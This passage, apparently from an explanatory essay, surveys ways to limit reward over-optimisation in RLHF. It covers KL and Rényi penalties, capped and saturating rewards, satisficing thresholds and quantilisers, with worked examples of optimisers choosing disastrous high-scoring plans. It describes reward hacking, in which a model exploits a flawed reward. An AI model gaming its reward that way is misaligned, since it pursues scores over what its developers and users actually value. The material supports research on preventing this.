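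In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of shape directly. They raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 1 stays 1 and a score of 2 becomes 256, but the order of the answers doesn't change. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the stretched rewards and used a stronger reward model to judge the results.

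The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with a penalty based on Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Rényi divergence of order 2, used in the last column of the table, takes the logarithm of the average instead, so making one rare answer far more likely raises the penalty much more. The heavy tails in this experiment were artificial, and the judge was a reward model. But the rewards kept the same ranking throughout, so a ranking alone doesn't determine how safely developers can optimise a reward.

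An updated version of Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most developers training models on human feedback still used the KL penalty in 2026. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs that succeeded without the penalty, and calls it a last resort because it limits the damage from a bad reward without correcting the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that distance from the reference model is a poor guide to where a reward model is reliable. Its method keeps training within the region that the reward model's data cover, and it avoided over-optimisation at distances where the KL penalty failed.

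### Capping the reward

A more direct remedy is to limit the reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their reward is the probability that people would prefer the new answer to a reference answer, calculated from the two answers' scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can't exceed 1.

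Fu and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters and had another AI compare its answers from before and after this training. After adjusting for length, the trained model won 0.1% of the comparisons when it was trained on the raw reward and 70.8% with the new reward. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation gave a win rate of only 0.03%, so normalising the unit did not solve the problem. Limiting scores to within one standard deviation of their running average also failed, perhaps because that cap rises with the scores.

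The method made less difference with some other models and training algorithms, and had a limited effect on the best performance reached during training. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to greater stability in the network that predicts future rewards. The results are therefore good evidence that saturating rewards help training, but not that the things people value level off in the same way.

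The drawback is that large improvements near the top of the range barely raise the new reward. Going from 3 points above the reference to 10 adds 0.047, slightly less than going from 0 to 0.2. If the first improvement removes a dangerous medical error and the second fixes a comma, training gives slightly more weight to fixing the comma.

A limit at the bottom of the scale can be even worse. Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Suppose a trade earns $1,000 with a probability of 99% and loses $1 million otherwise. On average it loses $9,010, but if the reward can't go below −$1,000, the expected reward is $980. A care robot whose scale goes no lower than a fracture would score a fatal fall the same as a broken wrist.

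Developers have to cap each reward as well as the average. A reward of a million once in 100,000 answers adds 10 to the average, which might still be below the cap on the average. Capping each reward at 10 reduces that contribution to 0.0001.

### Stopping at "good enough"

Developers could build a system that looks for an acceptable option and then stops, instead of one that maximises a score. Suppose there are 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are good and correctly score between 10 and 20. One disastrous plan scores 1,000 by mistake, and the rest score below 10. A system that maximises the score always picks the disastrous plan. A system that picks at random from all plans scoring at least 10 picks it on average once in 1,001 decisions.

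The outcome depends on the threshold, and if developers set it at 500, the system always picks the disastrous option. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the acceptable options falls back to that of an option picked at random.

Cross and colleagues favour quantilisers, which choose at random from a fixed top share of the options. A quantiliser that uses the top 10% would pick the disaster once in 1,000 decisions on average. It uses only the order of the scores, so raising them all to the eighth power would make no difference. However, a system that makes thousands of decisions would probably still choose a disaster eventually, and developers must choose which plans to include and what share to use.

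The quantiliser is also equally likely to pick any plan in its top share. If that share holds 1,000 plans, and the highest-scoring one really would help a million people while the others would help a thousand each, the quantiliser would pick the best plan only once in 1,000 decisions on average.
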